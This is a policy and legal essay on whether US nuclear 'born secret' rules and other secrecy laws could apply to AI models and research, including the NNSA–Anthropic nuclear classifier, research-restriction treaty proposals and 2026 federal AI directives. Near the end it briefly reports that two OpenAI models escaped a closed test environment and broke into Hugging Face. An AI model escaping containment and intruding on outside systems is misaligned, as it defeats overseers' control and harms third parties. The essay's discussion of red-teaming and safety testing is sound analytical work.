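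The commission also made an exception to the born-secret doctrine for new ways of separating isotopes, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Researchers could work openly until a method showed a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities of nuclear material. In 1972 the commission told anyone who had demonstrated a separation process to notify it and receive instructions. A similar threshold might help AI developers, who could test early models freely and would know when to notify the government.

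### Does an AI model contain or communicate Restricted Data?

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, applies the Act to AI models. It argues that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, and that there is a high chance this is true even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. The paper compares this to the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his design. The paper also says that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

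This is convincing for a detailed and correct weapon design, but less so for most answers about nuclear physics. An explanation of fission in a homework answer is basic science, which officials presume to be unclassified. The imaginary lab's model might also mistakenly describe a bomb that could never work. That answer would probably reveal no secret about a real bomb, but the lab's uncleared staff may be unable to tell. They may not be able to ask a cleared colleague either, because the Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate. If a user posts the model's answer online, a cleared physicist at the lab cannot tell the safety team that it is correct.

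It also matters whether the government already has the information. If a model reproduces a known weapon secret, officials can say that the secret was already Restricted Data and that the model's answer is another document containing it. But if a model produces a new way to enrich uranium, the lab has a stronger argument that only the secretary or the deputy can classify it.

**Who communicates the answer.** When a user types a question, software on the lab's computers sends back an answer that no employee has read. The lab could compare itself to a telephone company, which is not usually responsible for what callers say. But unlike a caller's words, this answer was composed by the lab's own product. Prosecutors could reply that the lab communicates through its model much as a publisher does through a magazine.

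The comparison with a publisher is closer, but *The Progressive*'s editors had read the article. A lab that has never seen its model's answer, and has no particular reason to expect it, probably lacks the state of mind that the crime requires. That defence would become much weaker once an official told the lab which questions produce the secret. If the lab then left the model unchanged, the government could seek an injunction against the next disclosure, with little need to prove what the lab had known about the first.

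**Whether a general warning is enough.** AI companies often warn that their models could help people build weapons. Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it was "substantially closer" to such risks than a year earlier. They think that once the government had shown the information was harmful, Warren inferred that the magazine had reason to believe it was. They suggest a court could infer the same about a developer, especially one that had warned of the risk in advance.

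The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin suggest another explanation. Before Warren ruled, officials had twice told the editors that this particular article contained Restricted Data and would help other countries. The editors had reason to believe this partly because the government had told them. A company that predicts some future model may be dangerous has not identified any data, disclosure or foreign nation. The warning could help show that the company knew it ought to test its models, but it should not be enough on its own for a conviction.

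A specific test result is much stronger evidence. If the lab's own experts report that version 4 gives correct design details in response to a particular prompt, the lab can hardly claim later that it had no reason to expect this. Testing for nuclear risk can thus increase a lab's legal exposure, and a cynical lawyer might advise against it. This is a good argument for the clear rules on reporting such results that Zhang and Henderson also want.

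Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear information from it, though perhaps only the weights that hold the information would be. If a developer can stop a model from revealing secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. A company that keeps its weights private can try to do this with filters.

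The regulations give this idea some support by defining classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If the training data included a leaked weapon document and the model can recite it, the weights contain the document much as a compressed file would. Unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so the leaked document could still be classified.

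The argument is weaker if the model derives the secret from ordinary physics. A physics textbook does not become Restricted Data because a brilliant reader could use it to design a bomb, and the weights may be comparable to the textbook and the reader combined. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, any sufficiently capable general-purpose model would be classified, even if its developers had never trained it on anything about weapons. Congress could classify such models by law, but the current definition covers data concerning nuclear weapons, and applying it to a general ability to reason is a stretch.

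Officials would also have difficulty classifying only some of the weights. Engineers usually cannot cut a single fact out of a model, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Officials would probably have to treat the whole model as secret or none of it.

Filters do not seem relevant to whether the weights are secret, since locking up a file does not change its contents, but they do affect what the lab communicates. A lab that keeps its weights private sends out one answer at a time, can block some answers and can repair the system after a failure. A lab that publishes its weights sends everything in them to everyone at once, and users can remove the safeguards. The case for an injunction is therefore strongest just before an open-weight release, when the government can still prevent the disclosure and the lab cannot promise to fix it later.

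Zhang and Henderson add that the Act might override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, which would leave the subject to the federal government. They also doubt that secrecy will work for long if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest paying more attention to later steps toward a weapon.

### One transcript from an evaluation

The imaginary lab has no nuclear contract. Suppose an uncleared physicist on its safety team asks its newest model about hydrogen bombs. The model gives the shape and material of a component, and a reason why other materials fail. The physicist cannot find this in any public source and thinks it may be right.

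The Department of Energy's rules apply anyway, because they cover any person, including a corporation, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. The lab may not have known about these rules until that morning, and it may have nobody trained to follow them.

Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may access Restricted Data. The physicist has already read the answer, but should not show it to a manager, the legal team or the engineers who could fix the model. Even a colleague with a Secret clearance from the Defense Department might not qualify, since access to Restricted Data can require a separate clearance.

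The rules require the Office of Classification or another authorised Department of Energy official to review the transcript before the lab publishes it, and a specially trained classifier to review it if the lab wants to keep it private. The lab has no such classifier, so its sensible course is to telephone the department, say that a model may have produced weapon information, and ask how to deliver the transcript, since sending it by ordinary email could make the problem worse.

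When an agency forwards a document that existing guidance does not cover, the Office of Classification has 30 days to determine whether the information is already classified. If the information is new, the agency should learn the initial decision within 90 days of the office receiving the document. These deadlines apply to documents sent by agency officials, so a private lab might wait longer. During the review, the lab must protect the transcript at least as Secret Restricted Data.

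*Where it may be stored.* Before the review, the lab has to date the transcript, label it a draft or working paper, and mark every page with the highest classification it might have. But the lab has no approved place to keep the transcript. Its evaluation software has probably saved the conversation to a shared database, copied it to a cloud company's servers and included it in a nightly backup. The lab can quickly cut off access to the database, but it should ask the department before deleting or moving the copies, because officials may want to know where the text went.

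Some of the physicist's other records might also be secret. A statement that the model failed one test of nuclear knowledge probably reveals nothing about weapons, but the physicist's question might reveal a great deal if it contained half the design. As under the executive order, officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless items, so 400 transcripts showing which design questions the model answers correctly might be secret as a set.

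The burden on the lab depends on whether the duty covers the whole model. If only the transcript is Restricted Data, the lab can easily isolate it. If the weights are also Restricted Data, the 100 employees who can access them may all need clearances, the foreign citizens among them may have to stop work, and the lab may have to shut down its public service. One classified answer could therefore give officials control over almost everything the lab does.

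The lab could try to trace the answer by searching the training data for a leaked document, or by training a smaller model without the suspicious texts and asking it the same question. If the answer depends on one document, officials have a reasonable argument that the weights contain a secret. The lab has a good argument that the secret appeared only in the transcript if the model derived the answer from public physics. No published ruling settles the matter. The lab would be wise to block the question and similar ones, because it now knows that another user might get the same answer.

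### How the government and Anthropic tested Claude

Anthropic avoided some of these difficulties by letting the government run the tests. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff tried to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to share dangerous nuclear information. They tested it in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. If Claude produced a secret there, the transcript would already be in a place built to hold it, and cleared experts could judge whether it was correct.

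Firstpost reported that Anthropic did not disclose any findings, so it is unclear whether Claude revealed anything sensitive. Anthropic kept offering its models to the public, and there is no public sign that the government considered their weights Restricted Data. But this is weak evidence about the law, since the testers may have found nothing that would have raised the question.

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups, and announced it in August 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

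The NNSA withheld classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA supplied and ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic's account does not mention whether any of its own employees read the transcripts from the secure environment.

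The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them. Real users' conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

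The arrangement gave Anthropic a useful defence without requiring its whole safety team to handle weapon secrets. It also made the company depend on the NNSA's judgement, because people without the classified information cannot fully check whether the list is too broad or misses something important. If the NNSA ended the partnership, Anthropic could keep using the classifier, but it would lose access to the experts who know which new answers are dangerous.

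## Proposals to make AI research secret from creation

Suppose a researcher at the imaginary lab finds a way to train the same model with a third of the usual computing power. Officials cannot classify the method under the executive order, because the lab developed it independently with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act does not apply either, because the method does not involve nuclear energy. Some AI safety researchers have discussed laws that would make such a finding secret from the moment of discovery.

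### How such a law would work

A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would define a class of AI findings and make everything in it secret, wherever it arose. As with Restricted Data, no official would first have to decide that a particular finding was secret. The law would let an agency release findings, and it would make it a crime to pass unreleased ones to unauthorised people.

The law would affect even a lab that never publishes anything. Today the researcher can explain the cheaper training method to anyone the managers approve. Under the new law, the researcher could not explain it to the engineers who would use it until the government had authorised them. Officials could therefore prevent the lab from using the method in practice, without forbidding its use, by refusing to authorise those engineers.

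### The proposals and their reasons

Mark and Scher discuss research secrecy alongside a licensing system for powerful models. They call both policies sound, though they do not specifically endorse prioritizing them. Their main argument for secrecy is that licensing models would not stop the underlying discoveries from spreading. They write that if computer chips are the fissile material of the future, advances in algorithms are the nuclear science. Secrecy could keep those advances from terrorists and rival states, and it could apply even to research done outside government.

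A draft treaty goes further and would stop some research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people know how to do so safely.

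The treaty proposal calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argues that limits on computing would fail without such restrictions. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would be monitoring its training. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

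Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning superintelligence, or make violations harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- methods for training across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities;
- advances in making AI chips; and
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the office could review it. The office could move the boundary between the two categories and change the definitions. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Article IX would require each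 country to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, imposes penalties and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

The treaty therefore differs from a law that only requires secrecy, which would let the imaginary lab continue its work with an authorised team. If the international office classed the cheaper training method as prohibited, the lab would have to stop working on it, even in secret.

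In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people obey such rules, but takes no position on which research to ban. Several would let outsiders watch a lab's daily work. The lab might have to register its research plans, submit results before publication, let an AI system read all its code, and accept resident auditors. Its researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or excessive surveillance, and suggests automated checks that pass only possible violations to a human.

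Aaron Scher is an author of all three works, so they are not three independent endorsements. The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments lacked the political will to adopt it in 2025. But the proposals are useful for working out what a born-secret law would require and whether American courts would allow it.

### Algorithms, weights and papers as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, so a challenge to the law would begin with whether AI research counts as speech. A scientific paper clearly does. Software is harder to classify, because it both expresses ideas and makes machines do things.

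The leading dispute is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. By Mark and Scher's account, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Arms export law required a licence for such software, which Bernstein argued stopped him from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that the software was protected speech. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court declined to extend this protection to object code, the version written for machines.

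Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages, discuss them and study similar ones in graduate courses. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine, as object code does. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Other appeals courts have held that code can be expressive while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

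The distinction between algorithms and weights is plausible but not always clear. Some researchers study weights to learn how models work, so a lab that published its weights for them could argue that it was sharing scientific information. The government would answer that most people who download weights want to run the model. A court might then protect a paper about the weights but not the weights themselves.

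The imaginary lab wants to keep its training method private, but a memo explaining the method to twenty engineers still communicates ideas between people. The First Amendment should therefore remain relevant even if the public never reads the memo. But the lab would be in an awkward position to argue for free speech, since its own employment contracts forbid the engineers to discuss the method outside the lab. Mark and Scher think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research.

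The lab's better argument is that it can change its own secrecy rules. It could publish the method, license it to a hospital or explain it to a newly hired foreign researcher, and a born-secret law would take away that choice. But the lab might have no free-speech argument for the model weights, even though they are its most valuable possession.

### What the government would have to prove

If AI research is speech, a law that keeps people from sharing it would probably lead to prior restraints, which courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher point out that labeling information secret does not by itself create a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers were classified when newspapers obtained them, but the restraint began only when the government asked courts to stop publication. An AI secrecy law would likewise raise the issue of prior restraint when officials enforced it.

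Under the test that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. An attempt to block publication of the cheaper training method would probably fail this test, because a foreign rival would still have to learn the method, obtain enough chips, train a model and then use it to do harm. That could take years, and the government might be able to stop the rival at several points. The government could much more easily block publication of step-by-step instructions for disabling a particular power grid.

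Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, note that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, and that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Newer evidence about AI in general would help the government, but the government would still have to connect the danger to the particular finding. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted a slower kind of harm, and another judge might do the same for AI.

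A licence to release models would be easier to defend. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the rules are clear, officials decide promptly, a court can review the decision and the government must justify any refusal. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

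Congress could try to gain these advantages by letting a lab apply to release a finding, get a quick decision, and appeal to a judge. The government could then argue that the law is a licensing system. This argument would be weak if officials refused nearly every application, or if the lab could not see the evidence against it.

None of these cases settles what happens when a lab wants to keep its method from the public but share it with 100 employees. The lab could argue that officials are deciding in advance who may speak to whom. The government could compare the rule to a safety procedure for handling dangerous materials, and add that the lab already restricts the same conversations. The lab has the stronger argument when officials exclude people it wants to include. But a lab that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue, and a former employee who wants to publish would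 have more reason to.

### Why Congress would probably have to legislate

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to act, mainly because of recent rulings on the powers of agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so imposing secrecy on the industry would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for a secrecy law because presidents use it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict information.

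A president might avoid the argument about agencies by claiming a constitutional power to protect national security, but that power is a much weaker basis for controlling a private researcher's notebook than for classifying the government's own information. A president also cannot create a new federal crime. Similarly, the treaty would need legislation to impose penalties, and its Article IX requires countries to pass whatever statutes are necessary.

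A statute would also help the government in court, as the Atomic Energy Act did in the *Progressive* case. It could still be challenged under the First Amendment, because Congress cannot authorise a restraint that the Constitution forbids.

Congress would then have to decide how freely the agency could change the secret class. In ordinary rulemaking, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60 and a final review 90 more, for a total of about eight months, not including drafting. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process because the technology moves faster. The exemption would have a serious drawback for the imaginary lab, because officials could add its main line of research to the secret class before the lab had a chance to explain what the change would do to its business.

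### How far AI resembles nuclear physics

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the proposals mainly by showing that a democratic government can keep private science secret for decades, and is less useful for designing a workable law.

**Defining the secret class.** A physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns plutonium or a weapon, and so whether the Atomic Energy Act might cover it. The treaty's test depends instead on what a finding might lead to, and Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Some of the most important algorithmic improvements work differently at small and large scale, so an idea that seems unremarkable when tested on a few chips could later make a huge model far more capable.

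Congress could choose a clearer rule, such as making secret any method that cuts training costs by more than half. But an engineer could evade that rule by splitting one large improvement into three small ones, and it might also cover a harmless method for training a speech recogniser. A broad definition would avoid such gaps, but most of a lab's technical staff might then work on secrets every day.

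Work on the atomic bomb began under wartime secrecy. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, says that many leading academic physicists had worked on the bomb, so peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war.

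AI researchers have no such shared experience, and there are many more of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, though perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They would keep what they already know, so a new law could cover only later findings, which other people might reach from the same published work.

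Secrecy can itself reveal information. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear scientists in the United States had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Silence from AI labs would reveal less, because they already keep many methods private. But if an agency published a precise definition of what research is secret, rivals would learn which lines of research the agency considered most important.

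Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industry as well as knowledge, but AI research can need much less equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Eight such chips cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, so a university department or a wealthy hobbyist could own them, and no known method would reliably find every such cluster. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power, so officials could watch the largest data centres, but some discoveries would happen elsewhere.

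**Civilian use.** No nuclear power industry existed when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, but the physicist Enrico Fermi still warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research stayed free of control. An AI secrecy law would apply to a large existing industry, and it would often cover the findings that made the industry's products cheaper and better. The imaginary lab's new training method would be a national secret, but it would also let the lab cut its prices. An agency that could refuse to release the method would therefore have great influence over whether the lab could compete.

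### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the United States government make a private invention secret. The patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. According to a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, which describes the system up to that time, an inventor who wilfully disobeyed could get two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

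An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it. The Act also let orders continue throughout a national emergency, and the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept them in effect until 1979. The number in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and stood at about 3,500 in 1980. Over four decades, the armed services' patent board requested more than 41,000 orders. Most of the affected applications involved some government interest in the invention, so these totals greatly overstate the number of independent inventors who received an order.

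Officials well below the agency heads made many of the decisions. The patent office could question an order but not refuse it. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified or considered whether the Act violated the First Amendment. Some orders stayed in force after the reason for secrecy had ended. The Air Force declassified Conductron's radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

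Inventors could seek compensation for the damage an order caused. The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. It denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The largest settlements went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, received $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus annual payments for future use. The department argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and did not want the product.

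The imaginary lab could make a stronger claim for compensation, because it sells to the public and could show how much the training method would have saved. If the method would have cut its costs by $200 million a year and officials released it after three years, the lab might eventually recover the $600 million but still lose its customers to a foreign rival that found the method independently. A promise of compensation would therefore protect the lab's investors better than it would protect its market position.

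The lab can avoid the present Act by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Once it applies, withdrawing the application may not help, because the patent office told Congress that an order covers the invention even after the inventor abandons the application. Under a born-secret law, not applying would no longer protect the lab, because it would come under the government's control by making the discovery.

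### The dispute over public cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, resembles AI research more than nuclear physics does, because researchers can do it with mathematics and ordinary computers, and businesses need the results. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that the growing amount of cryptography research outside government would help foreign governments make better codes or break those the United States used.

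The House Committee on Government Operations traces what happened next through letters and memos. In June 1975, a researcher with ties to the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that only the NSA could lawfully fund cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the foundation official responsible, put new grants in the field on hold. Six days later, the foundation's lawyers replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's lawyers did not know of one either.

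In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. When Weingarten disagreed, they said they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to let NSA experts review the technical quality of research proposals, but would not accept secret objections. Three weeks later, one of the officials thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the proposals' security implications, which it had not agreed to do.

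In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a computer security device invented by George Davida, a professor whose research the National Science Foundation had funded. A House committee later called the order unjustified. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, blamed inadequate attention to how officials applied the law, and required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. The agency cancelled 62 orders in one year and had seven left by 1980.

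In August 1980 the foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman did not want the NSA's money and asked what would happen if the agency tried to classify his results and he refused. He feared losing his funding without a fair hearing.

The evidence of government pressure is mixed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to withhold grants and that the government had not harassed researchers, but it found that vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarship. The House committee was more critical, finding no law or policy that gave the NSA authority over public research in cryptography and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born secret.

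The NSA's concern was reasonable, since better foreign codes would make its work harder. But the cryptographer Martin Hellman argued that other countries could build strong codes anyway, while weak public codes would expose American businesses to spies and criminals. Secrecy in AI research involves a similar trade-off. Keeping a method for finding software flaws secret might deny it to attackers, but would also deny it to the companies that have to repair the flaws.

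The NSA could influence academics largely because they needed federal grants. The imaginary lab pays for its own research, so officials could not stop its work by withholding a grant. A born-secret law would instead give them the legal authority that NSA officials had only claimed. The House committee also warned that if Congress did nothing, regulations or agreements between officials and researchers might make cryptographic research born secret.

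## How federal security assistance brings classified information into AI labs

AI labs can receive government secrets by agreement, even without a born-secret law. In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that invite, but do not require, AI companies to work with defence and intelligence agencies. One, an executive order, set up a secret test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The other, a memorandum, offered labs help with their security.

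Officials were reacting to models that find software flaws very quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns, and that by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things.

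The first is "a classified benchmarking process", which scores models on a fixed set of tasks to measure their "advanced cyber capabilities" and determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is slightly unclear whether this phrase covers only the choice of threshold or also the decision about whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes it covers both, which is the more natural way to run such a system.

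The benchmark should easily meet the ownership-or-control condition because the government produces it. The government also produces the results when officials run the tests themselves, even though a lab owns the model. Results from the lab's own tests of the same model remain the lab's information.

The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework.

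The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. It adds that collecting these details in federal systems could make those systems a target. However, submitting a model should not make its weights classifiable, because lending officials a copy does not give them authority over the original.

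The order also states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This stops officials from citing the section as a legal basis for blocking a release, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, a company could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

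Another part of the order created a clearinghouse where AI companies and the government find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE. The order does not make the clearinghouse classified. It depends on a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. The law was due to expire on September 30, though Congress was considering an extension.

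### Help for "willing" companies

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, signed on June 5, comes closer to an assistance-only arrangement. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers.

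The section attaches no penalty to refusing, though another clause tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It also does not say which kinds of help require access to classified information. Most could come in either form:

| Help | Possible without classified access | Requires classified access |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Declassified warnings and signs of attack | Secret signs of attack, or how the agency knows |
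| Joint red-teaming | Tests with known methods, or a list of repairs | Learning how a secret technique works |
| Personnel vetting | Background checks that end in advice to the employer | The secret reasons for a warning about someone |
| Joint security research | Work that starts from public methods | Work that starts from an agency's secret methods |
| Data-centre security | Guards, locks and ordinary network monitoring | Defences designed around a secret attack method |
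| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Advice and tools cleared for general use | Classified tools |

Whether a lab needs classified access depends on how much it has to know. The government can tell a lab to replace a network switch without revealing any secrets. The lab needs access only if its engineers have to understand the attack, perhaps because they wrote the switch's software and nobody else can repair it. By giving Anthropic its list of warning signs, the nuclear agency showed that sharing unclassified information can be practical.

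An agency may still prefer a classified briefing, because writing and approving a declassified version takes time and the original report already exists. When a threat is urgent, the quickest option may be to brief the few people at the lab who hold clearances and let them work out what they can tell everyone else.

Vetting staff is probably the form of federal help most likely to lead to clearances. The RAND researchers thought that background checks that result only in advice would need new legal authority, and a presidential memorandum cannot grant authority that a statute withholds. The clearance system already exists, so officials who want to start vetting a lab's staff soon may use it even when the jobs involve few secrets.

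Two other parts of the memorandum could bring classified information into companies that sell to national security agencies. Officials had 90 days to issue a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels". A lab might therefore have to pass a test whose details only its cleared employees can read.

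### What is known about the August framework

Around the August 1 deadline, officials finished the framework required by the executive order, but they did not publish it. On August 4 they described it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

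The only sources for the terms are people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table separates their accounts, mostly from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), from the text of the order.

| Subject | Text of the order | Press accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks |
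| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review of models as close to release as possible |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director determines coverage | Officials from several parts of the administration |

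The two descriptions of a covered model do not quite match. Sources told Axios that the framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". An outside developer cannot tell whether the secret cyber benchmark determines both, or whether officials can also designate a model for some other danger, such as its knowledge of biology, which would go further than the order.

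Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies they might later add open models, which the framework now excludes. Some people in the industry complained that officials gave little guidance on how the framework would work, while others said it was meant to change with the technology. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is also unclear whether a company may still share a covered model with foreign governments. If the imaginary lab has promised a British agency early access for safety testing, it needs an answer before it joins the framework.

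**Limits on the lab's own staff.** Axios reported a surprising term, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, as does Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, in a court filing. Both rely on Axios's report, so there is only one account of the term, from people who may have described it loosely.

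The limit could be mild. The imaginary lab might have to log every use of the new model and cut the number of people who can access its weights from 100 to 40. The limit might even apply only to the copy that the reviewers use. At the other extreme, it could bar everyone at the lab from using the model for a month. AI companies use unreleased models in their own work, so the lab would lose its best programming tool while a competitor outside the framework kept using its own.

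Some limit on who can use an unreleased model is reasonable for safety, because the model can do damage. Mitchell notes that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its most advanced models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. With fewer users, a spy also has fewer people to recruit.

None of these accounts mentions clearances for the employees who keep access. The lab would accept the limit by agreement, and the model would stay unclassified. But a framework that lets officials decide who at the lab may use the lab's own model, even for 30 days, goes beyond assistance, because it gives them a small, temporary form of operational control.

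### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The Act lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

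Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order makes only the benchmark classified. It also cites a White House official who defended not publishing the framework, telling Axios that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit concluded that the framework appeared to be unclassified, both because of this evidence and because officials had shown it to private companies.

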